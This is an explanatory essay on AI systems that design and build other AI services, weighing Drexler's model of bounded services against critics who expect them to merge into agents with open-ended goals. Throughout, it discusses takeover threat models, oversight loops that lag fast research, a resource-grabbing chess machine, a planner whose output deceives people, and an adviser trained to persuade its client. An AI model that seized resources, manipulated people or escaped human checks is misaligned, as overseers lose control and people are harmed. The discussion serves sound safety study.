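# AI systems that build new AI services: safety and strategic consequences

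## What it means for AI to build AI services

Service-building AI designs, trains, tests or upgrades other AI systems, alone or together with people. The product may be a narrow tool, such as a program that sorts a company's post, or a broad assistant that handles many kinds of work and can perhaps build further systems itself. This work is central to the account of advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The report describes a growing collection of AI services that would come to cover nearly every task people want done, including "the service of developing new services". In 2019 the working examples were few and technical. AI companies now hand much of their own programming to AI. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models had written more than 80 per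 cent of the company's newly merged code.

### The terms

Drexler takes the word "service" from software engineering, where it means a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The glossary of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, adds the limits that matter for safety, defining an AI service as one that delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. Translation fits this definition well because the job ends once the text is translated. A translator is a narrow service because it does one kind of task, while a research assistant that searches the literature, writes code and drafts letters is a broad one.

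Both descriptions cover what a system does for its user, not how it works inside. Many services in 2026 run on the same foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and adapts to many tasks. The translator and the research assistant may differ only in their instructions, tools and permissions.

An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing its own actions. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk that shares its title with the later report, Drexler said that nobody has a sharp definition and suggested using the word for systems that plan, interact with the world and are best understood as directed toward goals. By that test, a self-driving car is an agent but a translation system is not, even if it has learned a great deal of history or chemistry. The car is also a service, and its goal ends when the passenger arrives, so knowing that a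 system is an agent is not enough to know how broad its goals are or how long they last.

In recursive improvement, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. This can happen through many separate tools and the people who use them, without any system altering itself. Recursive self-improvement is the stronger case, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor with little or no human work. Associated Press reporters found that some laboratories use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others use it only for a fully autonomous process (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Anthropic uses the stricter definition and says it has not achieved recursive self-improvement.

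### One service, from request to upgrade

Drexler divides service development into eight tasks, which in practice overlap and repeat. Suppose an insurer asks for a system that sends simple claims straight to payment, difficult ones to an adjuster and suspicious ones to the fraud team.

| Task | What people did in 2019 | What an AI agent can do in 2026 | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
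| Model human concerns | Analysts interviewed claims staff and lawyers | Read the complaints file and the regulator's rules, and draft a list of likely objections | Which concern wins when quick payment and fraud control conflict |
| Interpret the request | A data scientist turned "urgent" into something measurable | Propose several meanings and show how each would have sorted last year's claims | What "urgent" means |
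| Suggest an implementation | The data scientist chose a type of model from experience | Build rough versions of several designs and compare their cost and accuracy | The budget, and which customer data the system may use |
| Ask for clarification | The team held meetings | Send questions where the files leave a point open | The answers |
| Develop and test | Engineers wrote the code and clerks labelled old claims | Write and run the code, label claims, find and repair faults | The pass mark, and whether to release |
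| Monitor | Engineers watched error rates | Read the logs continuously and report odd patterns | When to switch the service off |
| Assess feedback | Staff read complaints in batches | Group complaints and corrections by probable cause | Which complaints have merit |
| Upgrade and test again | The team retrained the model from time to time | Train a new version and rerun the earlier tests | Whether the new version replaces the old |

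The insurer is hypothetical, and the 2026 column assumes that what Anthropic reports about its own software and research work also holds for insurance. An ordinary insurer may benefit less, because Anthropic's staff know the models unusually well and the company has an interest in reporting good results.

Most problems in such a project start early. The insurer's archive records the order in which staff dealt with past claims, and it is tempting to use that order to define urgency because the data already exists. A model trained on it will also learn to prioritize claimants who telephoned every day, because staff served them first. An agent can find this pattern and ask whether the insurer wants to keep it. Drexler also expects help from models that predict human approval, trained on the enormous written record of people judging one another's actions. Such a model could predict that nearly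 everyone would object to a sorting rule, or that opinion would be divided, in which case someone at the insurer would have to choose.

Development and testing changed most between 2019 and 2026. Drexler reported in 2019 that automated methods could already tune a neural network's settings and search for better network designs, but a person had to define the search space. A Claude agent in 2026 can take an underspecified problem and work out the method. Anthropic describes a standard exercise in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model, rewrites it to run faster, times the result and tries again, while a fixed set of checks guards against mistakes. The insurer's agent would improve the accuracy of its sorting in the same way. People supply the fixed checks, and the quality of the service depends heavily on them. If the test claims include no flooded basements, the agent can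 pass with a service that handles flooded basements badly. Even in an open-ended research project that Anthropic's agents ran from first hypothesis to final result, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

Conditions can change after a service is released. For example, a hailstorm may bring in thousands of photographs of broken roofs. The service has processed few like them, so it sends honest customers to the fraud team. An agent that reads the logs may notice that adjusters are overruling the service more often than usual and trace the cause within hours. It can then train a new version on the hail claims, and the version in use doesn't need to learn anything. Drexler stresses this separation of learning from performance because a released system can be a fixed piece of software, while a separate development process can pool the experience of many copies and test their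 replacement before anyone relies on it.

### When the order is for a builder

Suppose the insurer now orders a broad system from which any department can request new services. The legal team asks for a contract checker and the claims team for a fraud detector. The fraud detector needs to analyse photographs, so the broad system builds another service to do that, which only the fraud detector uses. Nobody at the insurer requested this extra service, and perhaps nobody there knows it exists.

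The insurer can no longer use a fixed set of old claims to check whether its purchase works, because the services the system will build do not exist at the time of the test. The developer has to examine how the system builds them, checking whether it asks when a request is unclear, tests what it makes and stays within its permissions. The decisions in the last column of the table also recur with every new service. A manager can make each one in person for two services a year, but for two hundred the insurer must either hire people to make them or write standing rules for the system to apply. Some cases will arise that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

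A system that can build many kinds of services does not have to be an agent with open-ended goals. In Drexler's account, developing a capability means implementing a system that provides it, and the builder itself can stay unchanged. Each order for a service can be a bounded job. But the insurer could also give the same software the open-ended goal of keeping the cost of claims down and let it decide which services to build.

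### Three arrangements under one name

Talk of "AI building AI" covers three arrangements that call for different evidence.

In the oldest form of AI building AI, models help people do the work. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that for years developers have used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic's agents now also run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, while its researchers choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust.

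When AI builds a product for a customer, such as a claims sorter for an insurer, the product does not help improve later AI models. Drexler distinguishes basic research, which produces algorithms and training methods used in further research, from application development, which uses those results without feeding back into research. Cheap custom services could therefore change many offices without changing the pace of AI progress.

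The remaining arrangement is AI that builds its own successor. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that each version of Claude could build the next "without human involvement". Scientific American's report on the same essay used a looser threshold, "little human input", which would include a laboratory where a few people still approve the plans.

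Elon Musk gave an example of the confusion in March 2026, when he said of xAI's Grok models that "every successive model is built by the one before it". This sounds like succession, but he then added that the process was not yet fully automated, which describes assistance. Most such claims can be sorted by asking whether the output is used to develop AI and whether a person chooses what to make. For a laboratory that uses coding agents, the answer to both questions is yes. For the insurer's claims sorter, only the second answer is yes, and for an AI that builds its successor, only the first. The model's name does not show which case applies, because a company can sell an insurer the same coding agent that its own researchers use.

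### Where the idea comes from and where people disagree

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form. Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, sometimes cited as 1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the version in which a "seed AI" improves itself, and asked how its makers could set the starting conditions so that humanity survives. Drexler kept the feedback in Good's argument but dropped the single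 machine. He argued that research consists of many separate tasks, that AI can take them over one after another, and that the technology as a whole can then improve quickly without any agent improving itself.

Bostrom and Drexler disagree about whether the systems that do the building will have aims of their own, or will come to act together as if they had. A machine that can design a better machine produces the explosion Good described only if the next improvement does not become too hard or too expensive to find, and people disagree about whether it will. They also disagree about whether humans can check development work that arrives faster than they can read it. Good's hopes depended on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Even if every AI builder were perfectly docile, other disagreements would remain. A system that can make a fraud detector on request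 may also be able to make a tool for fraud, so much depends on whether protective services keep up with harmful ones, and on whether a few companies and governments hold the best builders or almost everyone does.

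## The case that AI can build AI without self-directed agents

Writers on AI risk usually picture the self-improving machine of Good and Bostrom as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, pursuing a goal of its own in the world. Drexler told his 2018 audience that this picture dates from a time when theorists had almost no working AI to study. People were the only intelligent systems they knew, so they took a human decision-maker, removed the human details and kept a rational agent with goals. By 2018 they could look instead at real AI, which came out of research and development and performed tasks.

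In his report, Drexler considers two reasons to expect AGI agents anyway. Self-improving AI might almost unavoidably become an AGI agent, or such an agent might be so valuable that nobody could resist building it. He answers that AI can improve AI without such an agent, and that people who already have this kind of AI development would gain little from adding one.

### Automating research one task at a time

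The case begins with a short deduction:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The AI research tasks that machines cannot yet do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate and speed up all AI research tasks, bit by bit.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the argument depends almost entirely on the first premise, which Drexler offers as a hypothesis. He is addressing readers who already expect AI to match people at everything. They cannot consistently believe that AI research will remain a human job, unless something sets it apart from all other work.

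A senior person at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, once told Drexler that choosing hyperparameters, the settings engineers fix before they train a neural network, would require human judgement. Drexler replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" A DeepMind paper later described an automated method that did the job better than people. This is weak evidence that AI could do harder tasks, such as deciding which research direction deserves a year's work. Drexler concedes in his report that fundamental innovations will depend on human insight "for some time to come".

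Partial automation also matters, and this part of the argument needs the fewest assumptions. Suppose a researcher has one promising idea a month and needs three weeks of engineering to find out whether it works. A tool that cuts the three weeks to a day supplies no ideas, but it lets the researcher test many variations of each idea and combine it with other people's. Drexler cites a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that "a bunch of slightly new ideas" can have a big impact when they work well together. Much of the work of finding out which ideas work well together is routine.

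The deduction holds for any technology and any order of automating the tasks, so it gives no basis for predicting how fast the process will go or when it will finish.

### Improvement without a self

An AI laboratory invents training algorithms, writes benchmarks (standard tests of ability), searches for better network designs and sometimes designs chips. None of these jobs requires a system that can do all of them. For example, one tool might find a better training algorithm, and engineers could use that algorithm to train a better tool for designing networks. If the new tool found a design that costs less to run, the savings could fund more experiments on algorithms. Every tool in the laboratory can improve this way without rewriting itself. Each does a finite job until someone replaces it with a newer version.

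Drexler calls this recursive technology improvement. The whole stock of methods, components and tools improves, and the systems that build AI are products of that stock. He expects each hour of human work in a laboratory to yield more and more progress, with no obvious limit. The process can produce agents, since customers will want some, but he regards them as products rather than "a natural or necessary engine of progress".

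Building a single self-improving agent would require all the same functions, from algorithm research to testing, but developers would also have to integrate them tightly into one autonomous system, which is a harder engineering problem. Drexler thinks the agent looks simpler only because theorists treat it as a single unit and don't describe what is inside.

Drexler also argues that powerful AI services would exist before the first powerful AGI agent. In the usual takeover story, a machine becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good at modelling the world, planning and seizing control. For a while, then, its makers have an excellent AI developer that cannot yet overpower anyone, and they know from its weaker predecessors how to train and apply such systems. Drexler expects them to use it on particular development tasks, as they used the earlier systems, rather than seal it up and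 leave it to improve itself. This only helps if the interval is long enough to use. He thinks it will be because small successes and failures nearly always come before large ones, as small aircraft crashed before large ones did.

### "Stable systems build stable systems"

Drexler distinguishes between the ability to learn quickly, for which we call a child intelligent, and the ability to solve hard problems, for which we call an expert intelligent. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. In software the two abilities are easy to separate, so the insurer's claims sorter can stay fixed while its builder trains a replacement. Drexler thinks people confuse the two when they assume that a very intelligent machine must keep changing while it works, which is a natural assumption because people learn on the job and keep what they learn.

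In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and a score strengthens the ones that work. Once training ends, the system acts without receiving any score, and it need not include the algorithm that trained it. Reinforcement learning may look like an exception because people often describe its products as seeking reward, but that description is based on the score used in training.

Companies also have a strong commercial reason to keep development separate from use. If a driver meets a certain hazard once in 10,000 hours, a self-driving car that learned only from its own trips would take about that long to encounter it. A fleet of 100,000 cars encounters it ten times an hour, and one central team can use those cases to train an update for every car. In general, a fleet of *N* systems gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time, and each system bears 1/*N* of the training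 cost. A manufacturer whose cars each learned alone would fall behind, regardless of its views on AI safety.

Keeping a product fixed between updates helps safety because testers can examine the exact version people will use. Test results for a system that rewrites itself may soon be out of date. Drexler applies the same rule to the builders when he writes that "stable systems build stable systems". The system that builds the insurer's claims sorter is also a fixed version. Upgrading it is another development job, which another builder can do. Builders may end up upgrading one another, a regress he calls "loopy, not infinite".

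### Why optimization can narrow a system

Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, including survival, greater intelligence and more resources. Around 1990, Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer who chaired Drexler's doctoral committee, gave Drexler the example of a machine that aims to play the best possible chess and could do so by turning everything within reach into chess-playing hardware. On this view, a machine becomes more dangerous as it optimizes harder.

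Drexler replies with another of Bostrom's ideas, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a highly intelligent system could have the final goal of translating one sentence. Seizing a data centre would not help with the translation and would delay it. The shared intermediate goals are useful to agents whose final goals concern the indefinite future, and most services have no such goals.

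He goes further and argues that strong optimization can make a system safer. Engineers who optimize a race car produce something that can't carry forty passengers. The condition is that the task has limits and that the developer counts costs as well as results. One way to write this down is as a score:

*score = Q − aC − bS*

Here *Q* is the quality of the finished task, *C* is the computing power used and *S* is the harm from side effects. The developer chooses the weights *a* and *b*, and may set *a* well above the market price of computing to discourage unnecessary use. A claims sorter that models the stock market raises *C* without improving *Q*, so its score falls. The more strongly the developer optimises the score, the less the system will do this. If the developer sets both weights to zero and lets *Q* count results into the indefinite future, the same optimisation again favours a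 system like Minsky's chess machine.

AI development since 2019 has contradicted part of this argument. Drexler predicted that an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path". The large foundation models of 2026 translate, plan routes and write code, because one expensive training run serves many products and developers have little reason to remove abilities that a particular product doesn't need. The weaker claim still holds that a system's task can be limited even when its knowledge is almost unlimited, as with the translator that has learned chemistry.

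Many limited services might still add up to one agent with unlimited aims. Some writers on AI safety expected this because of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if it assigned a number *u* to every outcome and chose the action *a* with the highest expected value:

*EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × u(outcome)*

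The theorem doesn't show that any sufficiently competent system, or group of systems, must be maximizing something across the whole world, because, as Drexler points out, it requires very little. A system that never acts meets its conditions, and so does one that values all outcomes equally. A system that acts only once can't be inconsistent. A translator can meet the conditions with a *u* that depends only on the current page.

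The theorem also doesn't imply that a group of agents acts as a single agent. There is no standard way to add up different agents' utilities, and game theory has many cases in which rational agents reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available one. A client can also ask one service to find faults in another's plan, an option that is overlooked if the two are treated as a single agent. These points show that a collection of services need not behave as one agent, but they don't show that it won't. Drexler accepts that agent-like behaviour could emerge unintentionally and calls this "a real concern".

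### What an AGI agent would add

A person who can learn any job has general intelligence, even if she only ever holds two or three. Drexler treats this capacity to gain new abilities as the core of general intelligence. In his comprehensive AI services model, the service that develops new services provides this capacity. If customers can order any service they can describe, they already have what they wanted from a general machine. Drexler said that "comprehensive" in the model's name expresses the same generality as "general" in AGI. He avoided the older term because people associate it with an agent.

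The model's conclusion that an AGI agent can't offer a service outside a comprehensive set is true almost by definition, because anything the agent could offer would count as one more service to develop. This doesn't settle whether the agent would do the same work better or for less money. On that question, Drexler relies on engineering experience. Developers can test components separately and reuse the reliable ones. They can also have independent systems check a design, which is difficult when the designer, the critic and the tester are all parts of one agent.

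Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies AI risk, imagined telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer and listed things the instruction fails to rule out, such as stealing resources and kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler doubts that anyone would assign the task that way. Medical research consists of modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals, allocating money and treating patients, and the law already requires human approval for several of these steps. Different systems could do the technical jobs at a superhuman level without any of them having "cure cancer" as its goal.

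In the talk, Drexler also questioned whether anyone could train a single system to be good at everything. He asked what reward would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and robot tennis, and concluded that these are separate tasks. Developers have since found that a single objective, predicting text, teaches a model both chemistry and Greek. His point about separate tasks applies better to how people use such a model than to how developers train it.

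An agent with broad authority might still appeal to someone who fears a faster rival. Drexler agrees that speed will push people to let AI make tactical decisions, as in missile defence and financial trading. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. In the talk, he gives the example of a military commander who asks for several plans that weigh the effect on enemy forces, civilian deaths and international opinion differently. He guesses, reasonably, that leaders will keep such choices for themselves because they don't want to give up power.

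He still thinks someone will likely build an AGI agent unless others prevent it, since many people want to out of curiosity or ambition. He also writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He claims that the practical reward for building an AGI agent is small, and that a world with strong services would be better prepared for one.

### Fast research, slow applications

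Drexler argues that the conflict between speed and safety largely disappears once we separate two kinds of work and three ways for people to be involved in them. Competition seems to create this conflict because a laboratory that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't.

The results of basic research are used in further research and need not act on the world directly. The products of application development do act on the world directly, and most of the risk comes from them, although basic research sets the overall pace of AI progress.

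People can be involved in three ways with a research system that looks for better training algorithms day and night. A scientist *participates* if she approves each experiment before it runs, so the system has to wait for her. She gives *guidance* if she sets the objectives and judges the results, for instance by seeing how well the new algorithms work when other teams build products with them. *Monitoring* means watching what information the system receives, how much computing power it uses and what its finished components can do, so that someone can step in if there is a problem. Only participation takes place inside the research loop, so the laboratory can end it and let the research run at full speed while keeping both guidance and monitoring.

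Drexler says that basic research needs some guidance, though only loosely coupled, and that it can run at full speed without giving up human roles that may be critical for safety. He leaves open which misbehaviour the monitors should look for and how they should respond, and expects people at the time to work this out from experience. His argument also assumes that monitors can assess new components about as quickly as the loop produces them. If they can't, the laboratory must again choose between waiting and going ahead unchecked.

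Application development needs much more human guidance, but that guidance is part of making a good product. The insurer from the earlier example has to explain what "urgent" means, or it will get a sorter it can't use. A development system can help by setting out the limits of the job: its purpose, the actions it allows, the resources it may use and the side effects the client will accept. The system can use its model of human approval to decide when to ask a person. One answer can improve every copy of the service, so the human effort per user is small.

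This guidance is worth little if the system steers the person who gives it. To prevent this in systems that give advice, Drexler proposes training them to maximize the value of a plan *given that* the client accepts it. Suppose a client accepts a proposal with probability *p*, and an accepted proposal is worth *v*. An adviser trained to maximize *p* × *v* will prefer a plan worth 8 that the client accepts nine times out of ten (7.2) to a plan worth 10 that the client accepts half the time (5), and it gains by becoming more persuasive. An adviser trained to maximize *v* alone will prefer the better plan and gains nothing from persuasion. But Drexler admits that companies competing for customers may prefer the more seductive adviser.

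The guidance also comes from the client, but others are affected too. The insurer has every reason to make sure the sorter does what the insurer wants. A claimant wrongly sent to the fraud team has no part in development unless a law or a conscientious manager provides one. Drexler acknowledges the general problem, warning that systems that give people what they think they want can still have bad results.

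### What he describes, predicts and recommends

The model is partly an account of AI in 2019, partly a forecast and partly advice. Drexler acknowledges that it both describes and prescribes, but single passages often mix description, forecast and advice.

| Subject | Description (2019) | Prediction | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Automated tools do some technical tasks | Automation spreads until research needs few human insights | Watch research automation as an early sign of faster progress |
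| Finished systems | Developers build and test products for particular tasks | Services cover nearly every task at a superhuman level | Write guidelines around modular design, limited tasks and testing |
| AGI agents | Researchers discuss them and some hope to build them | Comprehensive services come first, and agents probably follow | Use services to study and contain them |
| Human control | Developers set objectives and judge results | People move from technical work to describing tasks and assessing performance | Develop AI that predicts human approval and supports guidance |

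He considers it fortunate that his description of AI development agrees with his advice, because developers will adopt safety rules more readily if the rules match what they already do. His proposed guidelines would start by writing down existing good practice, which would place little burden on researchers. This advantage lasts only while developers keep working roughly as he describes. If they come to find broad, loosely supervised agents more profitable, they will have to give up some of that profit to follow the same guidelines. The proposal also rested on his judgement that the AI of 2019 posed no catastrophic risk, so the first guidelines did not have to achieve much.

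Drexler's forecast is more open to challenge than his description. In his afterword, he writes that automation was already exceeding his expectations, and he calls it a robust conclusion that increasingly general services will come before advanced general agents. Evidence that AI automates research supports the claim about automation, but it supports the claim about which comes first only if the systems doing the research are themselves services with limited tasks.

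### The premises that carry the weight

Much of the case depends on the claim that useful tasks have natural limits or that people can set limits for them. Drexler believes this is true of essentially all practical tasks, and it is convincing for translation or bridge design. It is harder to apply to an ongoing goal, such as an insurer's goal of keeping claim costs down. The insurer could divide that goal into limited tasks, such as producing three proposals this quarter within a fixed budget. But someone would have to divide up the goal and judge every proposal, and the insurer may have bought the system to avoid that work. Elsewhere in his report, Drexler calls it an open question how many tasks are as naturally limited as translation.

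The limits also last only if developers and users choose to keep them. Keeping them is often more efficient and what the client wants, but some people profit from removing them. Drexler gives the example of a system with full internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. Such a system might bet on falling share prices and then crash a power grid. He attributes cases like this mainly to reckless or malicious people, but an ordinary company with better intentions could move in the same direction by extending a system's budget and permissions a little each time the last extension went well. His argument that AGI agents offer no compelling value would not prevent this, because the company would never have decided to build one.

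Finally, basic research has to stay isolated from the outside world. The system that searches for new algorithms runs code on real computers, and if it can reach the internet it can affect things outside the laboratory while it is still doing research, even though the algorithms themselves do nothing until someone uses them. The laboratory has to maintain the permissions and security that keep the system contained. Foundation models also blur the line between research and application, because one training run can produce both the next research tool and the next product. If a laboratory uses its newest model for AI research as soon as training ends, the model is in use before any client has had a reason to examine what it does.

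## The case that service-building systems become unified agents

Drexler's critics mostly accept that AI services will come before unified agents. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo finds it plausible that AI will replace people in most mentally difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that can do them all. For example, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding law as they do. But Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler over several months, expects the services to merge into something close to one system with an open-ended goal. If he is right, Drexler's model would describe the early steps well but fail in the period when AI becomes dangerous.

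Ngo sees a trade-off in the model between powerful services, which are hard to make safe, and weak ones, which are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. The insurer can trust its claims sorter because it does so little. But running a whole claims department this way would require connecting hundreds of such services, and a single system that understands insurance might do the work better.

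A broad system can still work on limited tasks, so the critics have to show both that the parts will merge and that the merged system will pursue something beyond its assigned task. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, treats these as separate questions in the LessWrong discussion of his 2019 summary of Drexler's report. He expects integrated systems to replace modular ones, but he thinks it is reasonable to predict that they will still specialize in limited tasks.

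### Why separate services would merge

Ngo doesn't see how anyone could divide the work of writing his comments on Drexler's ideas between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, reading and background knowledge, and that impression kept changing as he wrote.

Ngo objects to the requirement that each module have a job that people specified or can at least understand, not to modules themselves. He argues that developers will get better results if they let training shape the parts and the connections between them, because nobody knows how best to organize thought. If any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, but that label would not make the whole brain safe.

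He also points out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is cheaper to build one system that has them, and cheaper still if that system picks up new tasks as quickly as a person does. The insurer would then stop ordering fraud detectors and explain to the system what fraud looks like.

Services could also merge through a series of ordinary improvements, without anyone planning it. In the discussion of Shah's summary, the commenter jvmncs described a language model that supports a translator, a keyboard corrector and several text classifiers. Each product sends information about its errors back to the shared model, which improves them all. Shah agreed that this was possible and added that the shared model would become harder for people to interpret as it adapted to the products.

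Drexler replies that broad systems work better when they draw on components that learned one subject in depth. Children often run after balls in playgrounds but rarely on roads, so Drexler would give a self-driving car a model of human behaviour trained elsewhere. Foundation models get much of this benefit by learning about roads and playgrounds in the same training run. Their success supports Ngo's view of how developers build AI, but only on the merging of abilities.

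Ngo supports the claim about goals by pointing to humans, the only general intelligence we know. Humans are agents with open-ended goals who learned by acting fairly freely in the world, and many researchers in 2019 hoped to train AI similarly in simulated worlds. Drexler answers that curiosity and imitation can teach a system any number of skills without giving it anything like a person's life goals. He adds that even if the training did produce a risky agent, developers could extract its skills and put them into a smaller system with a limited task. One example of general intelligence is weak evidence about others, and developers have since made a lot of progress by training models to predict text, which is not how humans evolved.

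Merging could also leave many machines at work instead of one. *AGIs as collectives* argues that developers who train a single general system will have strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn. The copies could look just like Drexler's model, with one designing a product and another criticizing the design. But Drexler considers diversity among AI systems essential for independent checks, and copies of one model may all miss the same fault.

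### A system that chooses its own experiments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the action and keep the intelligence.

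Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that the agent will also be better at the calculation. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that a system learns more when it can choose what to learn from. Suppose the insurer's builder wants to know at what claim size adjusters stop approving automatic payment. Each test costs money because an adjuster has to read a claim. If the builder takes claims at random, the number it needs to find the threshold with an error of *ε*, as a fraction of the whole range, grows roughly as

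*1/ε*

If it can choose each claim in the light of the last answer, it can halve the remaining range every time, and it needs about

*log₂(1/ε)*

For an error of one thousandth, that is about 1,000 claims compared with 10. Real problems are noisier and rarely have a single threshold, so the reduction is usually smaller.

Some skills are almost impossible to learn from a fixed set of data. A collection of random robot-arm movements may not contain a single successful grip, so a system trained only on those movements would have no example of success to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and reached positions that never appeared in the human games.

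Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can match any tool, since it can always choose to only answer questions, and will do better wherever action helps. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. The proof concerns what is possible, but it becomes a forecast once we add that companies and armies compete and that those with better systems tend to win.

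The argument is strongest for AI development. A translator can benefit from choosing its training examples, but its job is to translate. Gwern lists choices that improve a neural network: which examples to train on, what new data to request, how fast to learn, what design to use and which experiments to run. These choices make up most of an AI developer's job, so a builder that isn't allowed to make them has to hand most of its work to someone else. Gwern imagines this leading to a service where a customer uploads examples and a monetary measure of success, and a top-level network searches for the best design using what it learned from thousands of earlier orders. This is very close to Drexler's service of developing new services.

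Long-term planning is also useful in AI development. If a laboratory judges a builder on this week's accuracy, the builder will adjust settings. Judging it on a year's progress may lead it to spend the week writing a better test, even though the test improves nothing until later. A competing laboratory therefore has a reason to keep lengthening the evaluation period, and each extension brings the builder closer to having the long-term goals that Drexler says services lack.

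The best reply is that choosing experiments is a limited kind of action. According to Drexler, designing an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task when the machines are given and the time is reasonably short. The builder that picks ten claims doesn't need an eleventh once it has found the threshold. I think this reply succeeds against Gwern's proof, which shows that good builders will act but not that their goals must continue after the project ends.

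This argument has less force against a laboratory that keeps extending the project. Gwern also concedes that such systems are harder to implement and can need much more computing power to train, and that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow their adoption. Another obstacle, according to Shah, is technical, since the methods of 2019 all produced systems that optimized over a limited period, and nobody knew how to use them for very long plans.

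### Taking people out of the process

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits what a company gains by speeding up only part of a process. If people account for a fraction *h* of the total time and everything else becomes instantaneous, the process can speed up by at most

*1/h*

Gwern applies this to a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions. In an AI laboratory, the share of time spent on human approval grows as the machines improve. If an experiment takes three weeks of engineering and one day of approval, approval takes less than 5 per cent of the time. Once AI cuts the engineering to a day, approval takes half the time.

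People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Ngo expects the same to happen to chief executives. Once an executive can't improve on one AI's advice or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The services would merge into a system that makes decisions and acts on them, and the owners might well tell it to maximize shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

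Drexler answers this argument about incentives partly by saying that leaders want to keep their power. He also says that a strategy people have approved in advance can include very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does. Advance approval works for decisions a company makes once a year, but it works less well for a laboratory whose strategy depends on the previous night's experiments.

Even a company that keeps its executive needs something to coordinate the services. Ngo imagines an overseer service that combines the others to carry out any task. It would need to understand the world broadly and work over long periods to supervise long plans. If the overseer had its own goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from limited services too, so they would still disagree about whether an overseer built that way could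 compete.

Ngo expects unified agents to overtake services eventually, since they would have a more efficient structure and work harder at improving themselves. He doubts that countries would cooperate well enough to stop people from building them. He concludes, less confidently, that technical researchers should concentrate on such agents even if services come first. To illustrate, if agents posed a 50 per cent risk and services a 5 per cent risk, cutting the risk from agents by a tenth would remove five percentage points, more than the four and a half removed by cutting the risk from services by nine tenths. His conclusion depends on agents being far more dangerous than services and about as easy to make safer.

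### Requests that are hard to divide

Drexler expects responsible groups to have time to use advanced services for defence before the first dangerous agent appears. In the comments on Shah's summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why they would have this time, since someone could join existing services into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as the services were good enough.

In Dai's example, someone asks a service that makes long-term plans for a plan to cure cancer. The service stops once it has delivered the plan, but that limit doesn't prevent the plan from deceiving people or even killing everyone. A person who reads the plan can reject it, but someone in a hurry could have the planner write for machines instead, connect it to a service that carries out plans, and connect that service to the internet. Drexler says an agent is harder to build because developers must integrate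 all its abilities, and Dai asked why connecting these services should be difficult.

Shah replied that the dangerous intermediate goals would now be in the plan rather than the planner. People could inspect the plan, check it against a model of human approval, or ask for something less literal than the best possible outcome. He thought this made the problem easier but admitted he couldn't really say why. His reply also assumes someone keeps the checks in place, but in Dai's example a person removes them.

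Peter McCluskey, another commenter, first answered that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a task to give software, and that people would divide it into narrower ones. After rereading the report, he concluded that Drexler does expect planning services powerful enough to produce dangerously broad plans, and expects senior decision-makers to restrict access to them. Such restrictions depend on relatively responsible organizations developing these services first, which McCluskey found plausible but called one of the weakest parts of the analysis. He could see no danger in combining a self-driving car, a translator, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover, but he wanted a better argument than "I spent a few minutes looking for risks, and didn't find any".

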